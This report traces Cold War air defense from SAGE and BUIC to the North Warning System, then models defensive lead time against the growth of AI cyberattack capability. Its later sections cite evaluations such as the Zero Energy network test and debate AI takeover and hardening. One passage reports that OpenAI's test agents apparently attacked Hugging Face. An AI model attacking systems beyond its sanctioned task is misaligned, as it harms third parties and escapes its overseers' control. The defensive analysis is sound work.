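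NORAD wanted backup computers at 70 radar stations and the Air Defense Command wanted 29. They settled on 34. The command chose sites with good radar coverage and nearby interceptor bases, at least 15 miles (24 km) from expected targets. That was more than three times the distance at which a one-megaton warhead could destroy a direction center. Each Burroughs computer would take reports from up to five large radars, follow 40 aircraft, compared with the 400 in SAGE's specification, and control ten interceptions at once.

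The number of sites mattered as well as their location. To send two missiles to every control center, an attacker would have needed 44 for SAGE alone and 112 for SAGE and a complete BUIC. A country with hundreds of missiles could still have done this, but in the early 1960s it would have used up many of them.

The Air Force paid for BUIC by cutting other parts of the ground network. In November 1961 it reduced its remaining order for one type of jamming-resistant radar from 17 to 12 and its order for new height-finding radars from 50 to 24. It also bought improvements for 86 of the small low-altitude radars instead of 136. The cuts were supposed to free about $100 million. BUIC made the defense more likely to survive a missile attack, but the cuts left it with fewer ways to counter jamming, which had done so much damage in the exercises.

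BUIC I, the first stage, had no computers. Crews at selected radar stations guided interceptors by hand, as they had before SAGE. BUIC I was ready in May 1963 but covered only the United States, because Canada agreed to take part too late. The first computerized site, part of BUIC II, opened at North Truro, Massachusetts, on September 1, 1965.

That was more than five years after the Air Force had cancelled the buried centers. In the meantime the Soviet ICBM force had grown from almost nothing to nearly 300. The Defense Department had cut BUIC II from 34 sites to 14, which were all working by May 1966. It planned 19 sites for BUIC III, which had a better computer, then cut those to 14 as well.

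General John Gerhart, who commanded the continental defenses, had objected in 1963 that the ten BUIC II centers expected by mid-1965 could control only about 100 interceptions, when he had more than ten times that many weapons. BUIC could keep a defense going after a missile attack, but a much smaller one than SAGE had been built to direct.

Two other proposals relied on movement. In September 1962 NORAD proposed putting the Burroughs equipment in vans and moving each set at random among three places about 25 miles apart. McNamara praised the idea but did not fund it. The Air Defense Command wanted to put a control center in an aircraft. Engineers argued for years about whether a radar looking down could pick out a bomber among echoes from the ground, until tests in the autumn of 1967 indicated that it could. The project became AWACS, the Airborne Warning and Control System, whose aircraft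 entered service in 1977.

### Which closures missiles caused

By 1963 the Air Force was also closing parts of the existing system. The table gives the main reasons, although most decisions had more than one.

| What closed | When | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Last two Texas Towers | January and March 1963 | Upkeep and disappointing performance |
| 28 intermediate DEW Line stations | July 1963 | The FPS-23 did not work well enough |
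| Six SAGE direction centers and 17 large radars | 1963 to early 1964 | Vulnerability to missiles and running costs |
| Mid-Canada Line | January 1964 in the west, April 1965 in the east | Overlap with other lines, running costs and missiles |
| Navy barriers | 1965 | Running costs and missiles |

The 28 intermediate DEW stations are the clearest case of equipment that failed. They existed to operate the FPS-23, whose failings the Air Defense Command had already reported. Closing them left 29 stations with search radars. The missile threat made closing them easier because warning of low-flying bombers seemed less urgent, but the stations would have been hard to justify even without it.

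Missiles also had little to do with the end of the Texas Towers. The Air Force had planned five, but in 1956, before Sputnik, a budget cut left it with three. By then officers were disappointed with the towers' ability to detect aircraft and worried about maintaining them. One collapsed in a storm in January 1961, killing all 28 people aboard. Radar aircraft that could send their reports directly to SAGE replaced the other two.

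The SAGE closures were more closely tied to missiles. In November 1962 McNamara proposed closing ten direction centers and 22 large radars to save $100 million a year. The chiefs of staff thought this went too far too soon, and President Kennedy approved closing six centers and 17 radars. McNamara was already paying for BUIC because missiles could destroy SAGE, so he had less reason to keep every center open. He also thought the bomber threat was declining.

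Cost and the missile threat are harder to separate as reasons for closing the Mid-Canada Line and the Navy barriers. Both might have been worth their cost if bombers were likely to arrive before missiles, but neither could warn of ICBMs.

The decline had started before the missiles arrived. In 1956 the Air Force cancelled 21 planned radar stations in Canada and a new interceptor because it lacked money. The number of Air Defense Command interceptor squadrons fell from 69 in mid-1957 to 41 at the end of 1960, then more slowly to 28 over the next seven years. The steepest part of the decline therefore came before McNamara took office and made his own cuts.

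### Canada's Arrow

The Avro Arrow was a supersonic Canadian interceptor designed to meet Soviet bombers over the north. Avro unveiled it on October 4, 1957, the day the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It first flew in March 1958 and performed well. On February 20, 1959, Prime Minister John Diefenbaker cancelled it, and about 14,000 Avro employees lost their jobs.

Diefenbaker said he cancelled the Arrow because the bomber threat had diminished and there were now other ways to counter it. Cost was at least as important. The Canadian air force had once expected to buy about 600 Arrows, but by 1958 it was considering roughly 100, so the development cost would be spread over far fewer aircraft. The United States was building its own interceptors and ordered no Arrows. The government had already cancelled the Arrow's expensive Canadian weapons system in September 1958, when it decided to buy BOMARC.

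In 1961, after cancelling the Arrow, Canada began flying second-hand American F-101 interceptors. Its government therefore still thought it needed piloted aircraft to meet bombers, but had decided that it could not afford to develop its own. This is evidence that missiles were not the only reason for the Arrow's cancellation.

The United States made a similar choice in September 1959, seven months after Canada, when it cancelled the F-108, a long-range interceptor designed to fly at three times the speed of sound. General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, said he could keep only one aircraft of that speed, and he chose a new bomber, the B-70, over the F-108.

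BOMARC caused a political fight in Canada because it carried a nuclear warhead, which Diefenbaker hesitated to accept. His government fell in February 1963, after the United States publicly accused it of breaking its promise. Lester Pearson, who had once opposed the warheads, won the election and signed an agreement in August to accept them. Four days later, the U.S. Air Force announced that it wanted to retire the BOMARC A, though Canada had bought the longer-range BOMARC B.

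### McNamara's case and the reply

McNamara had concluded that much of the network was obsolete or of marginal value. In February 1965 he told Congress that the interceptor force was larger than necessary, and he took the same view of SAGE. He estimated that about 100 Soviet heavy bombers could attack the United States, while General John McConnell, the Air Force chief of staff, put the number at 250. Norris and Cochran later counted 163 for the end of 1965.

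McNamara cared less about the number of bombers than about the order in which to build defenses. He put fallout shelters first, missile defense second and an advanced interceptor third, and said he would keep this order even if the Soviet Union deployed a supersonic bomber. McNamara (1964) had already combined offensive weapons, air and missile defense, and civil defense in one memorandum to President Johnson, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*.

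An example shows why he treated these defenses as connected. Suppose missiles destroy 70 of 100 cities and bombers then destroy half of the rest, leaving 15. A perfect bomber defense would save another 15 cities. If a missile defense first cut the missiles' toll to 35, 65 cities would survive the missiles, and a perfect bomber defense would save about 32 of them. The same interceptors would therefore save roughly twice as many cities with a missile defense as without one. The United States had no missile defense in 1965.

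The Air Defense Command answered that some of its force would survive to fight the bombers. *The Air Defense Command*, a September 1964 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, described a program to rotate interceptors and crews through airfields that Soviet planners were unlikely to attack. After the missiles landed, these aircraft would "meet the follow-on bomber attack." Because the DEW Line delayed the bombers by hours, the interceptors would have time to get ready.

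The command had tried dispersing its interceptors during the Cuban missile crisis, when it moved 161 of them from 28 squadrons to 16 dispersal bases. None of the bases was fully ready, but the move showed that a large part of the force could leave its home airfields at short notice. Canada refused to let the command use bases in Canada. The pilots would also have needed surviving radars and controllers, which BUIC could provide only on a small scale.

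In February 1968 McNamara accepted part of the command's argument. He told Congress that existing air defenses had made the Soviet Union change what its bombers carried, which greatly reduced the danger to American missile silos. Without those defenses, each bomber could have flown over several silos and dropped a bomb on each. He also wanted a thin defense to identify unknown aircraft in peacetime.

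McNamara had the stronger argument about protecting cities, since the defenses could not stop the missiles that would do most of the damage. But his own testimony also supported keeping some air defense, because even weak defenses could make a bomber attack harder. His policy largely reflected both points. He proposed cutting the bomber defense budget from $1.6 billion in fiscal year 1966 to $1.3 billion in fiscal year 1967, but he did not abolish bomber defense.

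### Why SAGE lasted until the 1980s

In November 1964 the Defense Department decided to keep 12 SAGE direction centers and close another four by mid-1968. Some of the remaining AN/FSQ-7 computers ran until 1983, 25 years after the first SAGE sector opened, although IBM had offered a faster and smaller computer before the opening.

SAGE lasted partly because its replacement was repeatedly delayed. In November 1966 Harold Brown, the Secretary of the Air Force, proposed replacing the old network with AWACS, a new interceptor and two over-the-horizon radars. He estimated that these would cost $342 million a year to operate, compared with $903 million for the existing system. McNamara approved the plan but attached conditions to the funds, and by 1968 Congress had refused to pay for either interceptor under consideration. The Air Force still had to identify aircraft approaching the country, which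 SAGE could do.

The Air Force had also hoped to use SAGE to direct civil aircraft. In 1961 it paid $6 million to the MITRE Corporation, a research company formed out of MIT's air defense work, to study the idea. The Federal Aviation Agency (FAA) was wary of taking on a system that reportedly cost $700 million a year to maintain. Its own study rejected SAGE that November but recommended connecting the military radars to new FAA control centers that looked much like SAGE.

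The FAA's civil controllers mainly wanted to keep aircraft on their flight plans and watched the busiest routes, while the Air Force wanted to find aircraft without flight plans and watched the approaches to the country. Even so, the two agencies began sharing the SAGE center at Great Falls, Montana, in December 1963. By April 1965 they had chosen 82 radars for joint use, and they developed a common converter to send the radar data to both agencies. When the Air Force replaced SAGE in the early 1980s, its new control centers still used radars shared with the FAA.

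### What SAGE did for computing

SAGE brought IBM a large order for computers that had to run day and night. It also paid for training many programmers and for equipment that sent digital data over ordinary telephone lines on a scale nobody had tried before. It is reasonable to credit SAGE with these things, since no other customer in the mid-1950s was buying a comparable network.

It is harder to credit SAGE with inventing magnetic-core memory, which was working in Whirlwind in 1953, before the National Security Council ordered SAGE. An Wang at Harvard had developed an earlier form of it. But the Air Force was already supporting Whirlwind for air defense, and the SAGE order helped IBM learn to make core memories in quantity. The project probably sped up the spread of core memory by some years.

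IBM used what it had learned from air defense to build Sabre, the reservation system it made for American Airlines in the early 1960s. Like SAGE, Sabre connected many operators to a central computer that kept a current record. But airlines had their own reasons to want such a system and would eventually have bought one from somebody even without SAGE. SAGE did little to bring about the change from vacuum tubes to transistors, which made its own computers look outdated in 1958.

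### From the DEW Line to the North Warning System

The shortened DEW Line stayed in service for another quarter of a century. By the mid-1980s Soviet bombers could carry long-range cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that fly low and are hard for radar to detect. A bomber no longer had to reach its target, so radar coverage of the north became more important again.

In March 1985 Canada and the United States agreed to replace the DEW Line with the North Warning System. Contractors installed the radars between the late 1980s and early 1990s. The Canadian part has 11 long-range and 36 short-range radars, all of which work without crews on site. The short-range radars do the job intended for the FPS-23, but with ordinary radar pulses.

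The horizon still limits the radars. By the formula given earlier, a radar 30 m above level ground can detect a cruise missile flying at 60 m only within about 54 km. At 900 km/h, the missile would cover that distance in less than four minutes. Modern cruise missiles can also travel thousands of kilometers, so a bomber can launch them over the Arctic Ocean without coming within range of the line.

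Filters meant to prevent false alarms have also caused trouble again. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed North America, NORAD adjusted its radars to show slower objects and began noticing many more of them. The DEW Line's designers had faced the same choice about what to filter out when they set the FPS-23 to ignore birds.

Over-the-horizon radar avoids part of the low-altitude problem because its waves come down from above, so an aircraft cannot hide below the horizon. The radar sends high-frequency radio waves up to the ionosphere, a layer of charged particles that bends them back to the ground roughly 1,000 to 3,000 km away. Echoes return the same way, and the radar uses the Doppler effect to pick out moving targets. But the northern lights disturb the ionosphere, as they did the DEW Line's radio messages, and small targets are still hard to detect.

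The United States built large radars of this kind in the 1980s, but the Cold War ended as they were becoming ready, and the Air Force soon put most of the equipment into storage. Canada revived the idea in June 2022 as part of a 20-year, C$38.6 billion plan for continental defense. In March 2025 it announced a partnership with Australia, which already operates such radars, to build an Arctic system for more than C$6 billion.

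Canada plans to put the radar's transmitter and receiver in southern Ontario. From about 44 degrees north, a range of 1,000 to 3,000 km would cover latitudes from about 53 to 71 degrees, ending just beyond the old DEW Line. A second radar is supposed to reach farther north. The government aimed to have the first radar operating near the end of the 2020s, and until then the North Warning System remains the main radar chain across the north. An Inuit-owned company has held the contract to run its Canadian stations since 2022.

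## Build time against the pace of AI-enabled attack

In 1954 the planners of SAGE had to guess what weapons the Soviet Union would use to attack in the 1960s. People who defend computer networks against AI-assisted attack have to make a similar guess, but months ahead instead of years. A simple model helps to compare the two problems. The comparison is this report's own analogy, based on evidence about each, and does not come from a published study.

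### A model of lead time

Let L be a defense's lead time, and let T be the time from the same decision until the attacker has a way round the defense, in large enough numbers to matter. The defense is then useful for

U = T − L

If T is shorter than L, the defense is late, however well it works. SAGE's last center in the United States opened 95 months after approval. Some time in 1962, between 96 and 107 months after approval, the Soviet Union acquired enough missiles to destroy most of the centers. The complete network was therefore useful against an attack that began with missiles for about a year at most.

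T depends on how the attacker improves. If its bombers fly faster or carry better jammers, the defense gradually becomes less effective, and its owners can upgrade it. But switching from bombers to missiles can make the same defense nearly useless, and upgrades may not help.

The arithmetic is easy for an attacker who keeps to one method. Suppose his capability doubles every D months, and the defenders build something that can cope with attacks M times as capable as those on the day they decided. Then

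T = D × log₂M

and the useful life is D × log₂M − L. Doubling the margin M buys only D more months, while every month cut from the lead time buys a month. When the doubling time is short, building sooner therefore tends to pay better than building stronger. No such formula applies to a change of method, because its date depends on what the attacker discovers, and a large margin against the old method gives no protection.

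### How fast the capability is growing

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports how well AI models perform self-contained hacking tasks. The institute estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by the AI company Anthropic, that length was 16 minutes. The institute limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), which kept the results comparable but understated what the models could do.

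In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, conducted a separate study using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The firm estimated that AI offensive cyber capabilities had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

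Western Electric built the DEW Line in 32 months. The table shows how much task length would grow in 32 months, and in five, if each growth rate held.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 5 months | Growth in 32 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 1.4 times | 10 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.5 times | 16 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 1.8 times | 49 times |
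| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.1 times | About 110 times |

A defense with a 32-month lead time would need a margin of 16 at the eight-month doubling rate to still be useful on the day it opened. At the 4.7-month rate, it would need a margin of about 110, or nearly 4,000 to stay useful for two more years.

These are extrapolations, and small changes in the doubling time alter them greatly. AISI's 4.7-month estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months when it left out one model at a time. Over 32 months, that range implies growth by a factor of 84 to 224. The institute also had only six tasks of eight hours or more. Multiplying Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes by 110 gives about 30 hours, well beyond the longest task, which was 12 hours.

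The figures also measure the length of a task, not its novelty or the damage it could do. Models might work a hundred times longer using only methods that defenders already know, and somebody might find a new method while the measured length stayed the same. The table doesn't show when a new kind of threat will arrive, just as tracking bomber speeds in the 1950s would not have shown when missiles would arrive.

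### The network that took five months to build

The institute has since run a test that comes close to measuring lead time directly. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls and no planted weaknesses, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

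Designing, building and securing the network took five months. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra got through in all 12 of its runs in November, and the older GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of the runs it finished. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's medians were 15.4 hours and $168.

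The five months it took to build the network is better compared with the time the models took to improve than with the five hours cited in headlines, which measures something different. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had ready by June 2026, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in early September, always succeeded. The gap between the two models was about three months, shorter than the time it took to build the network. Zero Energy was a test, so nobody was relying on it for protection, but it had no useful life as a defense against these models.

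The table suggests that task length should have roughly doubled in five months, which hardly seems enough to turn constant failure into constant success. One explanation is that a long attack has many steps, and a mistake at any of them can end it. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as The Last Ones does, and a model cannot retry a step that fails. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the attack 3 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step it succeeds 72 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it succeeds 97 percent of the time. Steady improvement at single steps can therefore look like a sudden collapse of the defense, and defenders who watch only whether attacks succeed would get very little warning.

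Several things made the test easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, and nobody defended the network during the attack. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the researchers intended, though no login credentials. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the models could have got in from outside. Twelve runs is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would still complete all 12 about one time in 20.

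The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that the institute nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling." Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, was more cautious about applying them to real organizations. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

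Another outside test found large but uneven gains. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models on real software and hardware, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Success rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level.

### A faster bomber or a missile

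For defenders, the exact doubling time matters less than whether AI has changed the method of attack or only sped it up. Evidence from real attacks in 2026 mostly suggests that it has only sped it up. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, in which models operated ordinary hacking tools and adjusted each attempt to the result of the last. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the agency said that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools gave attackers no capability an ordinary attacker lacked. The attackers gained speed, persistence and low cost. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

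The NCSC learned of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may be due to better reporting, since the agency issued guidance on such attacks that month and a serious attack on Britain's welfare department was in the news.

Numbers alone could have overloaded SAGE, and they can overload a security team even if every intrusion uses an old trick.

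Zero Energy is some evidence that the method of attack has changed. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests. Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática* reports the institute's view that this research played a significant part in their success. A defender who relies on recognizing known attacks would struggle against a system that invents new ones. But the models still had to find and exploit a weakness in a network, and a network with fewer weaknesses would have been harder to break into. This change is closer to bombers finding new routes past the radars than to the switch from bombers to missiles.

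### How fast defenses spread

A company can send copies of a software patch (a correction for a flaw in its program) everywhere within hours of writing it, far faster than anyone can build radar stations. Getting people to install the patch takes longer than sending it.

Google's security researchers measure the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it corrects. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the average as 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. A negative figure means attacks began, on average, before the patch was released. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes attacks before a patch's release as routine.

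The median time for full patching rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's report on the 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly study of security breaches. An organization that took 43 days would have finished 20 days before the average first attack in 2018, but 50 days after it in 2025.

This comparison is rough because it sets an average beside a median and counts only flaws that somebody attacked. The first attack also hits one victim, and most organizations with the same flaw may have weeks before anyone tries it on them. That time depends on how easily attackers can search for vulnerable organizations, and AI has sped up that search.

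Defenders are struggling partly because they have more flaws to patch. In 2025 the median organization had to patch 16 flaws from a government catalog of those that attackers are known to use, up from 11, according to Verizon figures in IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Organizations patched 26 percent of the catalog's flaws, down from 38 percent. Multiplying the median count by the patching rate gives about four flaws patched in both periods. The two figures can't strictly be combined this way, but the result suggests that defenders were fixing about as many flaws as before while the number they needed to fix grew.

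Haigh, who acknowledged that none of his advice was new, advised dealing with flaws "within hours, not days." For the median organization, that would mean working about forty times faster. Even then, it could not install a patch that had not yet been written. His other recommendations therefore matter as much: disconnecting systems that do not need the internet, monitoring continuously for intruders, and keeping tested backups so that critical services can continue after a break-in.

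If the 4.7-month rate holds, attackers improve by about 23 percent in the 43 days a patch takes to spread, compared with a factor of 110 over 32 months. A short lead time therefore helps a great deal, but larger defenses take longer to build. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency to which the NCSC belongs, is building an AI-powered national cyber defense that may take five years, according to a headline in ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. SAGE's first sector took 53 months. Over five years, the eight-month rate gives a factor of about 180 and the 4.7-month rate about 7,000. Neither number is a forecast, but both are large enough that a plan fixed at the start would be a poor choice, and the agency would do better to put parts into use as it finishes them.

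### Giving defenders the strong models first

AI companies can lengthen T by keeping their strongest models away from attackers while defenders use them to find and fix flaws. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the public version would refuse advanced hacking requests. It planned to widen access and loosen those restrictions for defenders through a program called Daybreak.

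The head start lasts until attackers get a model of similar ability. They can wait for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run and whose safeguards are easy to remove. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the British institute put such models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

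If defenders need 43 days to install a patch, a lag of six to ten months leaves them 140 to 261 days to find flaws and write patches. A lag of four to seven months leaves 79 to 170 days. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. The longer end of the range comes from the simulated networks, which resemble real attacks more closely, though the institute considers that evidence weaker because it had fewer tests of this kind.

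The calculation may overstate defenders' head start, because attackers might steal a closed model or trick it into helping them before any open one catches up. A small hospital with no security staff would also gain nothing from early access unless its software suppliers had it. A program like Daybreak therefore does more good if its first users maintain software that millions of others run.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows how quickly organizations responded to a real incident. It lasted from July 11 to 13, 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI found that AI agents it had been running in a security test had probably carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

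This response was faster than the response to most break-ins, but the attack lasted three days, and OpenAI identified the source, which was inside its own company, a week after it ended. Disclosure comes later than detection, so these dates don't show how soon Hugging Face's staff noticed the attack. Garbled messages on the DEW Line had caused a similar gap between detection and response. Investigators could shorten the delay without new technology by sharing records with AI companies from the first hour.

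### Whether hardening society can work

Patching fixes one flaw at a time. Some people want to go further with societal hardening, the effort to make computers, infrastructure and institutions harder to attack, whoever or whatever the attacker is. Its best-known advocate is Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) proposed "defensive acceleration," which means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers. Examples are air filters that remove any airborne germ and software mathematically proven to lack certain errors.

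Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues give another reason for hardening in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). The cost of building an AI system with a given ability falls over time, so more people can get one. Restrictions on the first developers therefore only delay the spread of that ability, and society has to use the delay to prepare.

In the model, general defenses are attractive because defenders do not have to guess the attacker's method. An offline backup restores a company's files no matter how the intruder got in. When the threat changed in the 1960s, the parts of the air defense that stayed useful were also general, such as warning and the radars that civil controllers could share.

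People can easily overestimate how many kinds of attack a defense will stop, as RAND did when it expected parts of SAGE to work against missiles. For example, even if nobody can break into a piece of software, an attacker may still be able to deceive its owner.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think hardening would fail against the attacker they fear most, an AI system far more capable than people, with aims its makers did not intend. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that such a system would win, although nobody can say how. Similarly, an amateur playing chess against the best program can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves. If they are right, defenders cannot prepare by listing methods of attack, because the decisive one would not be on the list. They therefore want an international agreement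 to stop anyone from building such a system.

A system that improves itself would also shorten the doubling time. Suppose the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fixed fraction r of the one before. The time for any number of doublings, however large, is then less than

D / (1 − r)

With D at 4.7 months and r at 0.8, the limit is 23.5 months. A defense with a 32-month lead time would be late whatever margin its builders allowed. Real growth would run into limits on computing power, electricity or time for experiments long before that, so the formula only illustrates why a fixed lead time is hopeless against such a process. The institute's estimate fell from 8 months to 4.7, but two estimates over overlapping periods are not enough to establish r.

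Buterin answered a version of this argument in his 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superhuman AI kills humanity. He objected that *AI 2027* has the attacker's abilities grow enormously while everyone else's hardly change. If AI could invent weapons capable of killing everyone, he argued, other AI systems would by then have helped people build much better protection. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a defending system strong enough for the job would be just as dangerous, since nobody knows how to give either system reliable aims.

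That reply is strong if one system becomes far more capable than the rest within weeks, but weaker if many systems of similar ability improve together over years, because defenders could then rely on models they'd had time to test. The measurements so far come from models that people direct, working on networks much like today's, so they don't show which of these will happen.

Hardening could also be worth doing even if it eventually failed. An AI system would have to be more capable to do serious harm, and the months gained might be enough for governments to act. In the meantime, hardening would protect people against human criminals. But governments might see a visible defense and conclude that they need not act at all, a danger that critics of the DEW Line would have recognized.

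A halt would also take time to arrange. Governments would have to negotiate it, find the large computing centers and agree on inspections, and rival states would have reasons to delay. Besides hardening, Buterin suggested in January 2025 that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. The two camps disagree about how likely such an emergency is and how long it is safe to wait, but both would need the same monitoring of computer hardware, which would take time to build.

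### Where the comparison with the 1950s breaks down

The longest delays in building SAGE came from waiting for programmers. Defenders today also wait mainly for people, who have to approve changes, find forgotten machines and choose a night when a hospital can do without its records. Software can be delivered faster than concrete buildings can be built, but because of these delays, that obvious difference matters less than one might expect.

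AI can help to build defenses, whereas Soviet missiles did not make American radars quicker to build. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find software flaws. But AI shortens only the steps it can do. If ten of the 43 days of patching go to analysis and testing and 33 to approval and installation, making the first part ten times faster would still leave a total of 34 days. To save more time, organizations would have to let machines install patches without waiting for approval, and a faulty patch could then shut down as many computers as an attack.

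Defenders against AI-enabled attack are worse off than the planners of 1954 in one respect, because an attacker would not need years to build a force. The Soviet Union took more than five years to get from its first long-range missile test to a force of 36 ICBMs, each of which needed a launcher, fuel and a crew, and American planners had that time to respond. An attacker with a capable model can copy it at once. At the median price in the Zero Energy test, a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 runs. The attacker would still need a model without safeguards and a way into each network.

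Today's defenders are better informed than the Air Force was, though. The Air Force relied on peacetime exercises and uncertain intelligence, whereas the British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra itself before its release. The institute misjudged how long Zero Energy would last, as American analysts misjudged Soviet missile production, but it discovered the mistake in a simulation. Real attacks also happen every day, and defenders learn something from each one about what works.

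A single failure of cyber defense also usually does less harm than a failure of air defense would have. Stopping nine bombers out of ten was not enough to save the cities, but most break-ins cause only financial loss and days of disruption, and the victims recover. A defense that stops nine out of ten break-ins therefore prevents most of the harm, and it can remain useful even as attackers improve. This advantage would disappear if an attacker could use AI to do something irreversible, such as releasing an engineered disease, because a single success would then be disastrous, as it would have been with a bomber.
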